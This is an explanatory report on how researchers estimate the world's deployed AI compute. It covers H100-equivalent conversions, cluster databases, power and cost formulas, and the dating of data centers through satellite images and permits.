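# Estimating deployed AI compute from data center and hardware records

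## What is being counted, and in what units

Deployed AI compute is the combined capacity of the AI chips that are installed, powered and able to run on a given date. Several groups would like a worldwide figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) names governments that want to compare themselves with other countries, electricity grid planners, and policymakers who see compute as a possible tool for governing AI.

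No public register lists the world's AI chips, and the companies that design them do not consistently disclose how many they sell. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers and the MLPerf benchmark include only machines that their owners choose to submit, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, does not open its data center model to public analysis. Much of the public evidence comes from one research institute, Epoch AI, which publishes databases of chip sales, chip owners, GPU clusters and AI data centers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Epoch AI as an affiliation for three of its four authors, so agreement between the paper and the databases is weak confirmation. The units are easier to check because manufacturers publish the data sheets they are based on.

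### Chips, servers, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Sources differ on which chips they count. Pilz and colleagues include any chip in an existing dataset of machine learning hardware. They include other chips only if they support a number format common in AI training, have units dedicated to matrix multiplication, have fast memory, and have already been used to train a model on Epoch AI's list of notable models. The last criterion excludes chips that only run finished models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, does include such chips, in Amazon's Inferentia line, but it covers only NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei designs. Epoch AI says these five companies account for the large majority of the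 world's AI compute.

Chips sit in servers, together with ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and networking equipment. NVIDIA lists servers with four or eight of its H100 chips. Its later GB200 NVL72 is a full rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs, which NVIDIA says act as a single large GPU. Within the rack, one CPU and two GPUs form a "superchip", and each GPU consists of two pieces of silicon. The word "chip" in a press report can therefore mean different things. Epoch AI has found that when industry sources mention, for example, 50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Reading "chips" as superchips would give 100,000 GPUs, and reading it as racks would give 3.6 million.

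Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) defines a GPU cluster as a large quantity of accelerators on one continuous campus. If high-bandwidth networking links the accelerators, the cluster may also count as an AI supercomputer. An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that house AI chips and share a hardware owner or operator. Data centers open in stages over months or years, so a single site may hold clusters of different ages. The two kinds of record also overlap. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was already in Epoch AI's list of clusters when Epoch began to study it as a data center, so adding the two lists together would count its chips twice.

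### Sold, installed, running and used

Four quantities go by the name of "AI chips in the world", and each is a legitimate thing to count.

- **Chips sold** are those that a designer has delivered to a customer. The word is loose, because Google was for years the only direct customer for its own TPUs, and a count of sales has to include them. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online.
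- **Chips installed** are in their racks in a data center, but they may still lack power, cooling or a working network.
- **Chips powered and running** are installed, have electricity and are able to work. This is the quantity that "deployed compute" refers to. It includes a chip that happens to be idle for an hour.
- **Chips used by a given developer** are those on which a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains and runs its models, whoever owns them.

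A hypothetical cloud company might receive 100,000 chips, have 80,000 of them in racks by the end of the quarter, have power for 60,000, and rent 40,000 of those to one AI developer. A sales analyst would correctly count 100,000 chips, a building inspector 80,000, a grid engineer 60,000, and the developer 40,000.

The amount of compute a developer uses is the hardest figure to determine from outside, because AI companies rent from cloud providers such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for any particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, and Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset for each. Delivery and operation are easier to connect, at least roughly. When Epoch AI has to guess which chips are in a building, it assumes they enter service one quarter after they are sold.

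Each of these quantities can also be a stock or an addition. The stock is everything in place on a date; additions are what arrives during a period, usually a quarter. The relation is simple:

stock at the end = stock at the start + additions − retirements

Epoch AI records chip shipments in batches by period, designer and chip type. In January 2026, it announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that world capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. That total is the sum of all batches delivered, without subtracting retired chips.

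Fast growth limits the error from not subtracting retired chips. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, about 62% of the capacity at the end of a year was added during that year (1.6 divided by 2.6). After two such years, only 15% is more than two years old. Even if all of those older chips had been scrapped, the total would be only about 17% too high (15 divided by the remaining 85). The error would be larger if growth slowed.

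### Peak performance and the H100-equivalent

The number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity, since one new chip may do the work of many old ones. Researchers therefore count operations. A chip's peak performance is the maximum number of operations per second listed on its data sheet for a given number format. For numbers with a fractional part, the unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

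The number format specifies how many bits the chip uses for each number and whether the number is an integer or floating-point. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit floating-point formats, FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, and INT8 is an 8-bit integer format. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to multiply, and on many chips halving the bits doubles the peak rate.

From the A100 onwards, the matrix units in NVIDIA's chips can run twice as fast on networks whose zeros follow a regular pattern, a property called structured sparsity. NVIDIA normally advertises the doubled rate in its data sheets. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity, so it uses the lower, "dense" rate.

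The H100-equivalent (H100e) turns all this into a number of familiar objects. NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has an advertised FP8 rate of 3,958 teraFLOPS, or 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Half of that is the dense rate, and the conversion is

H100e = number of chips × dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

NVIDIA rates the GB200 NVL72 rack at 720 petaFLOPS at FP8, or 10 petaFLOPS for each of its 72 Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's table comparing chip generations shows that this is the sparse rate and that the dense rate is 5 petaFLOPS. Dividing 5 by the H100's dense rate of 1.979 petaFLOPS gives 2.53, so 50,000 of these GPUs amount to about 126,000 H100e.

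NVIDIA's June 2026 data sheet for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, lists 17.5 petaFLOPS at FP8 and marks the figure as dense, so each GPU counts as 8.84 H100e. An analyst who halved the figure out of habit would get 4.42 H100e and undercount the compute of every Rubin installation by half.

The choice of number format can matter as much as the choice of chip. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists a peak of 275 teraFLOPS for that older Google chip in "bf16 or int8", so the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. The H100's dense rate is about 989.5 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits. A TPU v4 is therefore worth 0.28 H100e at 16 bits but only 0.14 at 8 bits. A full pod of 4,096 chips comes to about 1,140 H100e at 16 bits and 570 at 8 bits.

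| Chip | Dense 16-bit rate (petaFLOPS) | H100e at 16-bit | Dense 8-bit rate (peta-operations per second) | H100e at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v4 | 0.275 | 0.28 | 0.275 | 0.14 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.312 | 0.32 | 0.624 | 0.32 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.979 | 1 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell (in GB200) | 2.5 | 2.53 | 5 | 2.53 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4 | 4.04 | 17.5 | 8.84 |

Epoch AI holds that the format usually makes no difference, because peak rates tend to rise in proportion as numbers get shorter. That is true of the three middle rows. The TPU v4's rate rises less than proportionally, while Rubin's rises more, with an 8-bit rate over four times its 16-bit rate. As more Rubin chips enter service, a world total will depend more on the format used to calculate it. Rubin's 8-bit figure also has to be the floating-point one, because its data sheet gives only 250 trillion operations per second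 for 8-bit integers, about an eighth of an H100's rate.

Mixing number formats produces errors that are easy to miss. Pilz and colleagues report 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for xAI's Colossus cluster, which led their list in March 2025 with 200,000 H100-generation chips. That figure is for 16-bit operations, so dividing it by the 8-bit constant of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives about 101,000 H100e, roughly half the actual number of chips.

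The unit also leaves out everything except arithmetic at one precision. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than Blackwell and a 50% higher 4-bit rate, but both chips count as 2.53 H100e because their dense FP8 rate is the same 5 petaFLOPS. Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy that rests on paper specifications. It is a reasonable unit for adding up different chips, but a poor measure of how much AI work they can deliver. Over the same year in which 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times, Epoch AI's index of capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times.

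### Power

A data center's electrical power is often easier to find out than which chips it contains, but reported power figures can also refer to several different quantities. The smallest is the thermal design power of the chips, roughly the most they can draw for a sustained period. It is up to 700 watts for an H100, so 100,000 of them account for 70 MW. IT power is the peak power available to all the servers and network equipment, including CPUs and memory. Facility power is the peak for the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site draws about twice the thermal design power of its chips, or roughly 140 MW in this example.

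The ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers, the operators of very large clouds such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence about the particular site. With 100 MW of IT power, a hyperscaler's site needs 120 MW and another company's needs 140 MW. In practice, estimators often have to work back from a reported figure to IT power. If a newspaper's "140 MW data center" refers to facility power, the IT power is 100 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 117 MW at 1.2. If it refers to IT power, the IT power is 140 MW. Confusing the two can put the estimate of chips off by 40%, even when the type of chip is known.

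Ordinary PUE, the figure that companies publish, is the energy used by a whole site divided by the energy used by its servers over a period, usually a year. If the servers use 700 GWh in a year and the whole site uses 770 GWh, the PUE is 1.1. Peak PUE should be somewhat higher, because cooling uses the most power on hot days and the site must have the capacity for them. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. For a site with 120 MW of facility power, that figure would imply about 110 MW for the servers, while a peak PUE of 1.2 would imply 100 MW. Epoch AI uses ordinary PUE to estimate peak power in its list of clusters, so the power columns of its two databases are not strictly comparable.

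### Three routes to an estimate

Researchers can list clusters from announcements, papers and existing rankings, and add up those with documented chips. They can also study facilities through satellite images, permits and company statements, and infer the chips from the cooling and power. Or they can start with chip sellers and use revenue, prices and disclosures to estimate how many chips customers have received.

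## Lists of clusters compiled from published reports

The Top500, which has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993, is missing most AI clusters. Owners have to run a benchmark called LINPACK to enter, which takes the machine and its engineers away from paid work. Pilz and colleagues note that cloud companies, which own many of the largest AI clusters, have little reason to do this. These companies sometimes publish promotional blog posts instead, and often keep the number and size of their largest systems vague so that competitors learn less. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to reduce scrutiny and avoid US sanctions.

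LINPACK is also a poor measure of AI capacity. It measures how fast a machine solves linear equations in 64-bit numbers, while AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle scores 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on the benchmark, about a quarter more than the 4.4 × 10¹⁷ of Japan's Fugaku. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and at 8 bits Eagle's peak is nearly seven times Fugaku's. Benchmarks such as HPL-MxP and MLPerf are closer to AI work, but few owners have adopted them.

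Commercial data providers have better access to the industry. SemiAnalysis and the news outlet The Information sell subscriptions to private databases of AI clusters, and the research firm Omdia sells a tracker of chip shipments. Their customers want business intelligence, so these products focus on the present and may leave out government and university systems. The providers usually do not disclose their methods or sources, and outsiders cannot check the figures.

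Some of those figures become public. Epoch AI's record for a later phase of the Stargate site in Abilene includes a SemiAnalysis estimate of 100,000 GB200 chips, 200,000 GB300 chips and 400,000 Rubin-generation chips. A public estimate and a commercial one may therefore agree only because one was taken from the other.

### Searching for clusters

Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim released the GPU Clusters dataset, then called AI Supercomputers, in April 2025. For each 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025, they ran nine Google searches, with phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". They collected the top 10 to 30 results from each search, up to 160 per window and about 30,000 in all. They also searched by country and year ("Albania AI supercomputer"), and ran a reduced search for 2016 to 2018 to identify the world's leading machines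 at the start of 2019.

The searches produced over 20,000 different web pages. The team instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list every AI cluster mentioned on each page, its owner, and the number and type of its chips. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates. The team checked these by hand and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find further sources. An Epoch AI employee then rechecked over 500 important entries, concentrating on very large systems, outliers and most of the Chinese ones.

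Manual checking is good at catching clusters that GPT-4o misread or invented, but it can't recover clusters that GPT-4o overlooked or that no search returned. The search phrases also named only three chips, NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100, and Pilz and colleagues say this may have slightly increased their coverage of those chips.

The team took further systems from existing lists, including the Top500. A Top500 entry often gives the total number of accelerator cores, which can be divided by the number of cores per chip to estimate the number of chips. The team tested this method on systems whose chip counts they already knew. Epoch AI's record for JUPITER, a German public supercomputer, quotes a similar calculation based on CPU cores. JUPITER has 1,694,592 CPU cores at 72 per CPU, which makes 23,536 CPUs, each paired with one GPU. The Top500 also lists 3,106,752 accelerator cores, which is consistent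 with this GPU count because it comes to exactly 132 cores per GPU.

Other entries came from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, since papers on models often describe the hardware. Others came from MLPerf results, a GPU rental marketplace and industry newsletters. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong.

### Deciding what belongs on the list

Under the paper's rule, a cluster qualifies if, on the day it becomes operational, it has at least 1% of the peak performance of the largest known cluster, so the threshold rises as the leading cluster grows. The comparison uses each cluster's highest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits. Epoch AI later replaced this rule with a fixed threshold of 1,000 H100e for clusters that opened after 2024, which was 1% of the leading cluster at the end of that year. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had raised the moving threshold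 to 2,000 H100e, so a cluster of 1,500 H100s that opened that month would fail the paper's rule but pass the later one.

Pilz and colleagues treat a single campus as the boundary of a cluster. They also considered counting only chips in a single building, or all chips within a few miles of each other. But the single-building rule would exclude well-connected clusters that span several buildings, and public reports rarely give precise locations. They mark a system as "Unclear" if its chips may be spread over several campuses.

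Each record describes a cluster at one point in time, normally when at least 80% of it can run a workload. Owners rarely announce that date, so the dataset usually gives the first date on which a source confirms the cluster is running, which is often weeks or months later.

If a cluster gains more than 20% in performance, or most of its chips change, Epoch AI creates a new record and links it to the old one. In totals, the new record replaces the old one from the day the upgrade starts running. Colossus grew from 100,000 chips to 200,000, and without this rule the totals would count 300,000. An expansion of 15% does not create a new record, so the dataset can understate clusters that grow in small steps.

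Two announcements may also describe the same machine under different names. The paper marks an entry as a possible duplicate if the chance that it is one exceeds 25%, while Epoch AI's guide to the data fields gives a threshold of 20%. The analysis omits whichever entry has less information. An entry with a 30% chance of being a duplicate is probably a separate cluster, so this rule is more likely to leave out real compute than to count it twice.

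Planned clusters stay in the dataset with the status "Planned", and every entry has a certainty rating such as "Confirmed", "Likely" or "Unlikely". The totals leave out planned and unlikely entries, which could otherwise inflate them greatly. One planned campus in Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million H100e, more than the 15 million H100e that Epoch AI gave for the entire world in January 2026. Epoch AI calls the campus figure a very rough estimate, based on its intended 5 GW of power and a completion date of 2030.

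The harder cases are clusters that an owner advertises by their maximum size, and the dataset has treated similar wording in different ways:

- CoreWeave, a cloud company, wrote in August 2024 that it deployed its H200 chips in clusters of "up to 42,000 GPUs". The dataset lists an existing cluster of 42,000 chips, rates it "Likely", and ranks it first in the world at that date.
- Google said it could build clusters of up to 26,000 H100s. The dataset lists one as planned.
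- Lambda Labs, another cloud company, offered clusters of 64 to 32,000 chips. The dataset lists 32,000 existing chips but does not treat them as a single cluster, so the main analysis excludes them.

Each decision is defensible, and CoreWeave's wording does suggest that the clusters already existed. But the entry for the world's largest AI cluster in August 2024 depends on reading "up to" as the size of an actual cluster.

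Chinese records are the hardest to check. Epoch AI withholds the names of Chinese systems, rounds their figures to one significant digit, and omits source links from the public version to stop owners from removing the underlying information. Pilz and colleagues also withhold their method for finding Chinese systems, and refer to earlier cases in which Chinese websites cited in public reports were redacted or replaced with malware. Rounding alone can change a figure by up to a third, since 15,000 chips become 20,000. Chinese announcements also often omit the chip type or the number format, and some give one total for several campuses.

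### From 825 entries to 389 systems

The full dataset at the time of the paper had 825 entries. The filters reduce it as follows.

| Filter | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 825 |
| Too small, or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicates | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | 36 | 598 |
| Certainty below "Likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned | 113 | 470 |
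| Operational before 2019 | 81 | 389 |

The "500 AI supercomputers" in the paper's abstract are the 501 of the 726 systems that the paper dates to 2019 or later. The paper describes the other 225 as older systems, but at least one of them must be a planned cluster. There are 113 planned clusters to remove, and the filters remove only 112 systems from the 501, leaving 389.

Pilz and colleagues use the 470 systems to calculate shares by country and sector, and draw on the 389 for trends since 2019. They calculate growth rates from only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. For reuse, Epoch AI recommends the processed download, which excludes low-certainty rumors, possible duplicates and clusters that may be spread over several sites.

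### From a chip's name to performance, power and cost

Announcements typically give little more than the name and number of the chips, so the remaining figures come from a companion catalogue of chip specifications. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 chips, and its successor database, *Machine Learning Hardware*, now has over 180. The database includes chips used to train notable models, chips that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and other chips clearly designed for it. Most values come from manufacturers' data sheets, while prices come from sources such as news reports and price archives.

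The catalogue lists versions of a chip separately when their specifications differ, as they do between the H100 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot and the SXM version in large servers. For the 40 GB SXM version of the A100, Epoch AI lists about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 8 bits, a thermal design power of 400 watts and a release price of $15,000. Those three values are enough to describe a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 A100s that opened in 2021.

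Its peak performance at 8 bits is about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 3,150 H100e.

For power, Epoch AI uses this formula:

power = thermal design power per chip × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

The overhead factor of 1.82 covers CPUs, network switches and storage, and comes from the specifications of NVIDIA's DGX H100 server. PUE accounts for cooling and electrical losses. A US government-funded report by Shehabi and colleagues (2024) gave an average PUE of 1.14 for specialized AI data centers in 2023, 0.29 below the national average. Pilz and colleagues subtract the same 0.29 from the national average for every other year, which gives 1.18 for 2021. The hypothetical cluster needs 400 W × 10,000 × 1.82 × 1.18, or 8.6 MW.

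The weak point is the factor of 1.82, because it is based on one server model, the DGX H100, but applied to every kind of AI hardware. The paper used 2.03, also based on the DGX H100. With a PUE of 1.10, the estimate for Colossus is 313 MW using 2.03 and 280 MW using 1.82. Power figures from the paper and the later dataset can therefore differ by about a tenth for the same cluster.

Owners have reported the power of only about one system in six. For those systems, Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the reported and calculated values. A high correlation does not rule out a consistent error, since a formula that always gave exactly twice the true value would have a correlation of 1. The formula gives 40 MW for Frontier, a US government machine, matching the reported figure. But it gives 69 MW for El Capitan, another US government machine, against a reported 35 MW, and 33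 MW for JUPITER against 18 MW. The formula may be too high in these two cases, but the reported figures are not all comparable either. The Top500, for instance, lists average power during the benchmark, which Pilz and colleagues multiply by 1.5 to approximate the peak.

Hardware cost follows the same pattern:

cost = price per chip × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first factor converts the price of a chip into its share of the cost of a complete server, the second adds the cost of the network between servers, and the third applies a 15% discount for large buyers. The 10,000 A100s have a total list price of $150 million, so the cluster would cost about $257 million before adjusting for inflation.

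Prices and discounts are mostly private, and the authors believe that 90% of true costs are within a factor of three of their estimates. For El Capitan, the formula gives $1.8 billion, while the reported cost is about $610 million in 2025 dollars. For JUPITER, it gives $1.1 billion, while the reported cost is $290 million, which is outside that range. Public laboratories often get larger discounts than companies do, so these comparisons may overstate the formula's error. According to Epoch AI's field guide, only 28 of 482 records include a reported cost, and most of those are for public systems, so few of the company estimates can be checked.

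If a report gives the power of a planned cluster but not its chips, Epoch AI estimates the cluster's computing performance by multiplying the power by the performance per watt of the chips it thinks most likely. For clusters several years away, it assumes that performance per watt will keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year. Epoch AI used this method for its Abu Dhabi estimate.

### Growth and location up to 2025

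The main trends that Pilz and colleagues report cover systems that opened between January 2019 and March 2025. The growth rates below are for the leading systems, with performance measured at 16-bit precision.

| Property of leading systems | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 2.54× | 2.35–2.74× |
| Number of chips | 1.60× | 1.45–1.78× |
| Performance per chip | 1.60× | 1.49–1.71× |
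| Power | 1.95× | 1.77–2.15× |
| Hardware cost | 1.92× | 1.76–2.11× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

Peak performance doubled about every nine months, with more chips and better chips contributing roughly equally. The performance of the fastest machine on the Top500, measured at 64-bit precision, grew by only 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023. Companies' leading systems grew by 2.7 times a year (2.5 to 2.9), compared with 1.9 times (1.6 to 2.2) for those of governments and universities.

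The intervals are narrow because the known systems lie close to a line. They do not account for clusters that the team never found. The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting date. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, and the paper puts Colossus at over 50 times its performance. Fifty-fold growth in a little over six years is about 1.9 times a year, whereas growth of 2.5 times a year would have produced an increase of about 280-fold.

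The two rates differ because the regression leaves out systems that opened before 2019, several of which were well above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues do not know whether those systems were the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset is missing others of similar or greater size. Many of the early machines were also built for scientific research rather than for training AI models. The 2.5 figure is a reasonable description of how quickly new leading clusters grew after 2019, but a poor guide to how much the size of the largest cluster increased.

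The United States had about 75% of recorded performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. A slightly later calculation by Epoch AI, using 417 clusters, gave 74.5% and 14.1%, with 4.8% for the European Union. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and Epoch AI warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five or more percentage points. The shares for earlier years are even less certain. China's recorded share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022, but according to the paper, it is unclear whether this rise was real or the data were too thin. All of these shares are based on where the chips are, regardless of who rents them.

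The size of the American lead over China depends on the unit. Pilz and colleagues list 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the United States and 1.9 × 10²⁰ for China, a ratio of 4.8. In H100-equivalents they list 850,000 and 110,000, a ratio of 7.7. They write "almost 9 times" in the text, which matches neither ratio. The H100-equivalent figures use the lowest-precision format that each system's chips support. A system with only a 16-bit rate on record therefore counts as half as many H100-equivalents as an H100 system with the same 16-bit performance. Gaps in the Chinese records may explain part of the difference between the two ratios.

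Companies' share of recorded performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, a change too large for most of these problems to explain. The true shift may have been larger, because companies are less likely than public owners to publish details of their systems.

### How current the dataset is

*GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives 6 September 2025 as the date of its last update. By April 2026, Epoch AI's page for the dataset described it as deprecated and referred readers to the institute's database of data centers. The documentation, *Data on GPU clusters* (Epoch AI, 2025), still offers a file "refreshed daily", but the records in it can be old. Epoch AI's table lists the second phase of Tesla's Cortex cluster as planned for 2025, and the second phases of xAI's Colossus 2 and of Stargate in Abilene as planned for 2026. Filtering the table for existing clusters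 gives roughly those that existed in mid-2025.

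## Finding and dating data centers with satellite images, permits and company statements

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI launched the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database that replaced its cluster list and is now called AI Data Centers. Its analysts check company disclosures and press reports against satellite images and permits, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Anyone can download and reuse the data from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) if they credit the source.

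### From a press report to a location

Epoch AI learns of most sites from others. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news outlets, social media posts, other organizations' databases and the older cluster list as starting points. Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a report in *The New York Times*. Its analysts had read that some of the buildings were in Madison County, but they didn't know exactly where. They searched the county in Google Earth until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, where they found buildings that could have been data centers. The buildings resembled an Amazon data center that the analysts had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed the find.

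The database now has two Amazon sites in the county. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* covers the one in Canton, which has an estimated 214,000 H100e, and its *Amazon Ridgeland* covers the other, which has an estimated 171,000. The search worked because Amazon reuses its building designs, so a company's first data center would have been harder to find.

Searching for one site can reveal others. While looking in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, the analysts came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites. If they can't find a site in published images, they use AI tools to search for documents and often find a permit with a more precise address.

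The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more pessimistic, concluding that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because the buildings may look too generic. The Mississippi case is consistent with this, since the analysts already knew the company and the county. Epoch AI's database is likely to miss sites that nobody has reported. Epoch AI acknowledges this and thinks the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The guide's author also worked on the database, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

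### What the images show

According to Epoch AI, three features in combination distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- Cooling equipment outside the building. AI chips give off so much heat that the equipment usually extends onto the roof or the ground nearby. It appears as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, which usually run on diesel. They are rectangular boxes in a row along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
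- A substation, which connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top. In China a building often covers it.

The Federation of American Scientists describes ways to tell data centers and their equipment from similar-looking objects in satellite images. Cooling units have fans, which backup generators lack. Cooling towers have a few large fans, and air-cooled chillers have many small ones. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. A warehouse may have as large a footprint as a data hall, but it has only trucks and loading areas around its edges. A substation next to a data hall may belong to a neighbor.

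Amazon's standard building is harder to identify from satellite images because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. The record for Canton lists the type of cooling as "Unknown", although its dated entries mention chillers. At such a site, analysts have to rely more on the generators, the substation and how closely the building resembles other Amazon buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space.

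The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers 10 meters by 10 meters. That is enough detail to see when a company clears land and puts up buildings. At Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used a series of these images to estimate when land clearing began and when the buildings got their roofs. But the equipment around a building is a blur at this resolution, because one Sentinel-2 pixel covers the same ground as about 1,100 pixels in a 30 cm image.

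The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images with a resolution of at least 50 cm for identifying equipment, and finer than 30 cm for the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI uses the number and size of fans to estimate a building's IT power, and looks for images at 30 cm or better when it needs to count them. At Abilene, such an image showed a row of units with 24 fans each, which the analysts recognized as air-cooled chillers.

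A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the guide, and clouds can hide a site on the day the satellite passes. Epoch AI buys existing images and orders new ones from companies such as Airbus and Vantor. Even so, the Canton record has only three high-resolution images. Information about most of what happened there between those dates has to come from free images, documents or inference.

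### What the documents add

Satellite images can't show how many buildings a company plans to build on land it has not yet cleared, and they often don't show who owns the chips. Permits and other public documents can provide some of this information.

The most useful permit is often the air-quality permit. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center with backup generators normally needs one. The permit lists at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. For example, a site with 50 generators of 3 MW each would have 150 MW of backup power. If the operator wants to keep the whole site running through a power cut, 150 MW is also a fair guess at the site's peak facility power.

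Permits for backup generators can lead analysts to underestimate a site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. An operator may accept that some work, such as a training run that can restart from a saved point, will stop during a power cut. If a site had 150 MW of backup capacity that covered only half its load, its true peak would be 300 MW, and an analyst who assumed full backup would underestimate it by half.

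Companies need an air-quality permit for gas turbines, whether the turbines supply main or backup power. The applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, and the facility's address and owner. Local governments typically also require building and water permits, and many publish them in online databases.

Tax agreements and grid notices are less direct evidence. In a tax abatement agreement, a local government lowers a company's taxes in return for investment, so the agreement typically describes what the company has promised to build. Epoch AI used one for Goodnight, a data center developed by Crusoe. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported announcements of large new electricity loads in 2024, many of them data centers. A load notice can show that a large customer is coming and how much power it wants, but the customer may never use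 all of it.

Company statements vary more in quality. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave both the power capacity and the number of GPUs for Abilene, which is unusually complete. Elon Musk has posted several times on X about xAI's two Colossus data centers.

In July 2024, a utility published a satellite image of the first Colossus site, in Memphis, marking an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. A later image showed a third substation of about the same physical size as the planned one, and the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW, for which it was building a substation. The inference was about right, but one success is weak evidence that a substation's capacity can be estimated from its physical size.

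Permits record what a company is allowed to do, which may differ from what it does. Schedules slip, and sites grow or shrink. Microsoft, for example, paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. In Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. An estimate based on the permits would have been too low in April and too high in October.

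Many places also publish no permits online, especially outside the United States, so plans for sites there are harder to see.

### Dating each stage

Construction follows a fairly regular order. Workers clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and walls. Cooling equipment and substations come next, and then the operator tests the facility and puts it into service. An analyst can use the date of each visible step to set an earliest or latest date for the others.

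The record for Canton runs from bare land to a projection for 2028:

| Date | Entry in the record | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 |
| 11 March 2025 | Builders are still installing generators and chillers on buildings 1–5 | – |
| 23 June 2025 | Buildings 1–5 operational | 214,000 |
| 4 October 2025 | All five buildings have their full cooling and backup generators | 214,000 |
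| 4 June 2026 | Roofs complete on buildings 6 and 7, nearly complete on 8, half complete on 9 | 214,000 |
| 1 March 2027 | Buildings 6 and 7 operational (projected) | 300,000 |
| 15 March 2028 | Buildings 8–12 operational (projected) | 514,000 |

The date in June 2025 is Epoch AI's inference from the facts that the roofs had been complete for five months and the generators were in place by 10 April. The October entry confirms that the equipment was there, but the buildings could have started at any point over several months. The record also adds all five buildings at once. If Amazon opened them one after another, the true total rose in steps, and the record is too low before June or too high after it.

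For buildings 6 and 7, Epoch AI allows nine months from roof to operation, because Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle, Indiana, took about that long in 2025. Using the five months it allowed for the first group would put their opening in November 2026, so their 86,000 H100e would be counted four months earlier.

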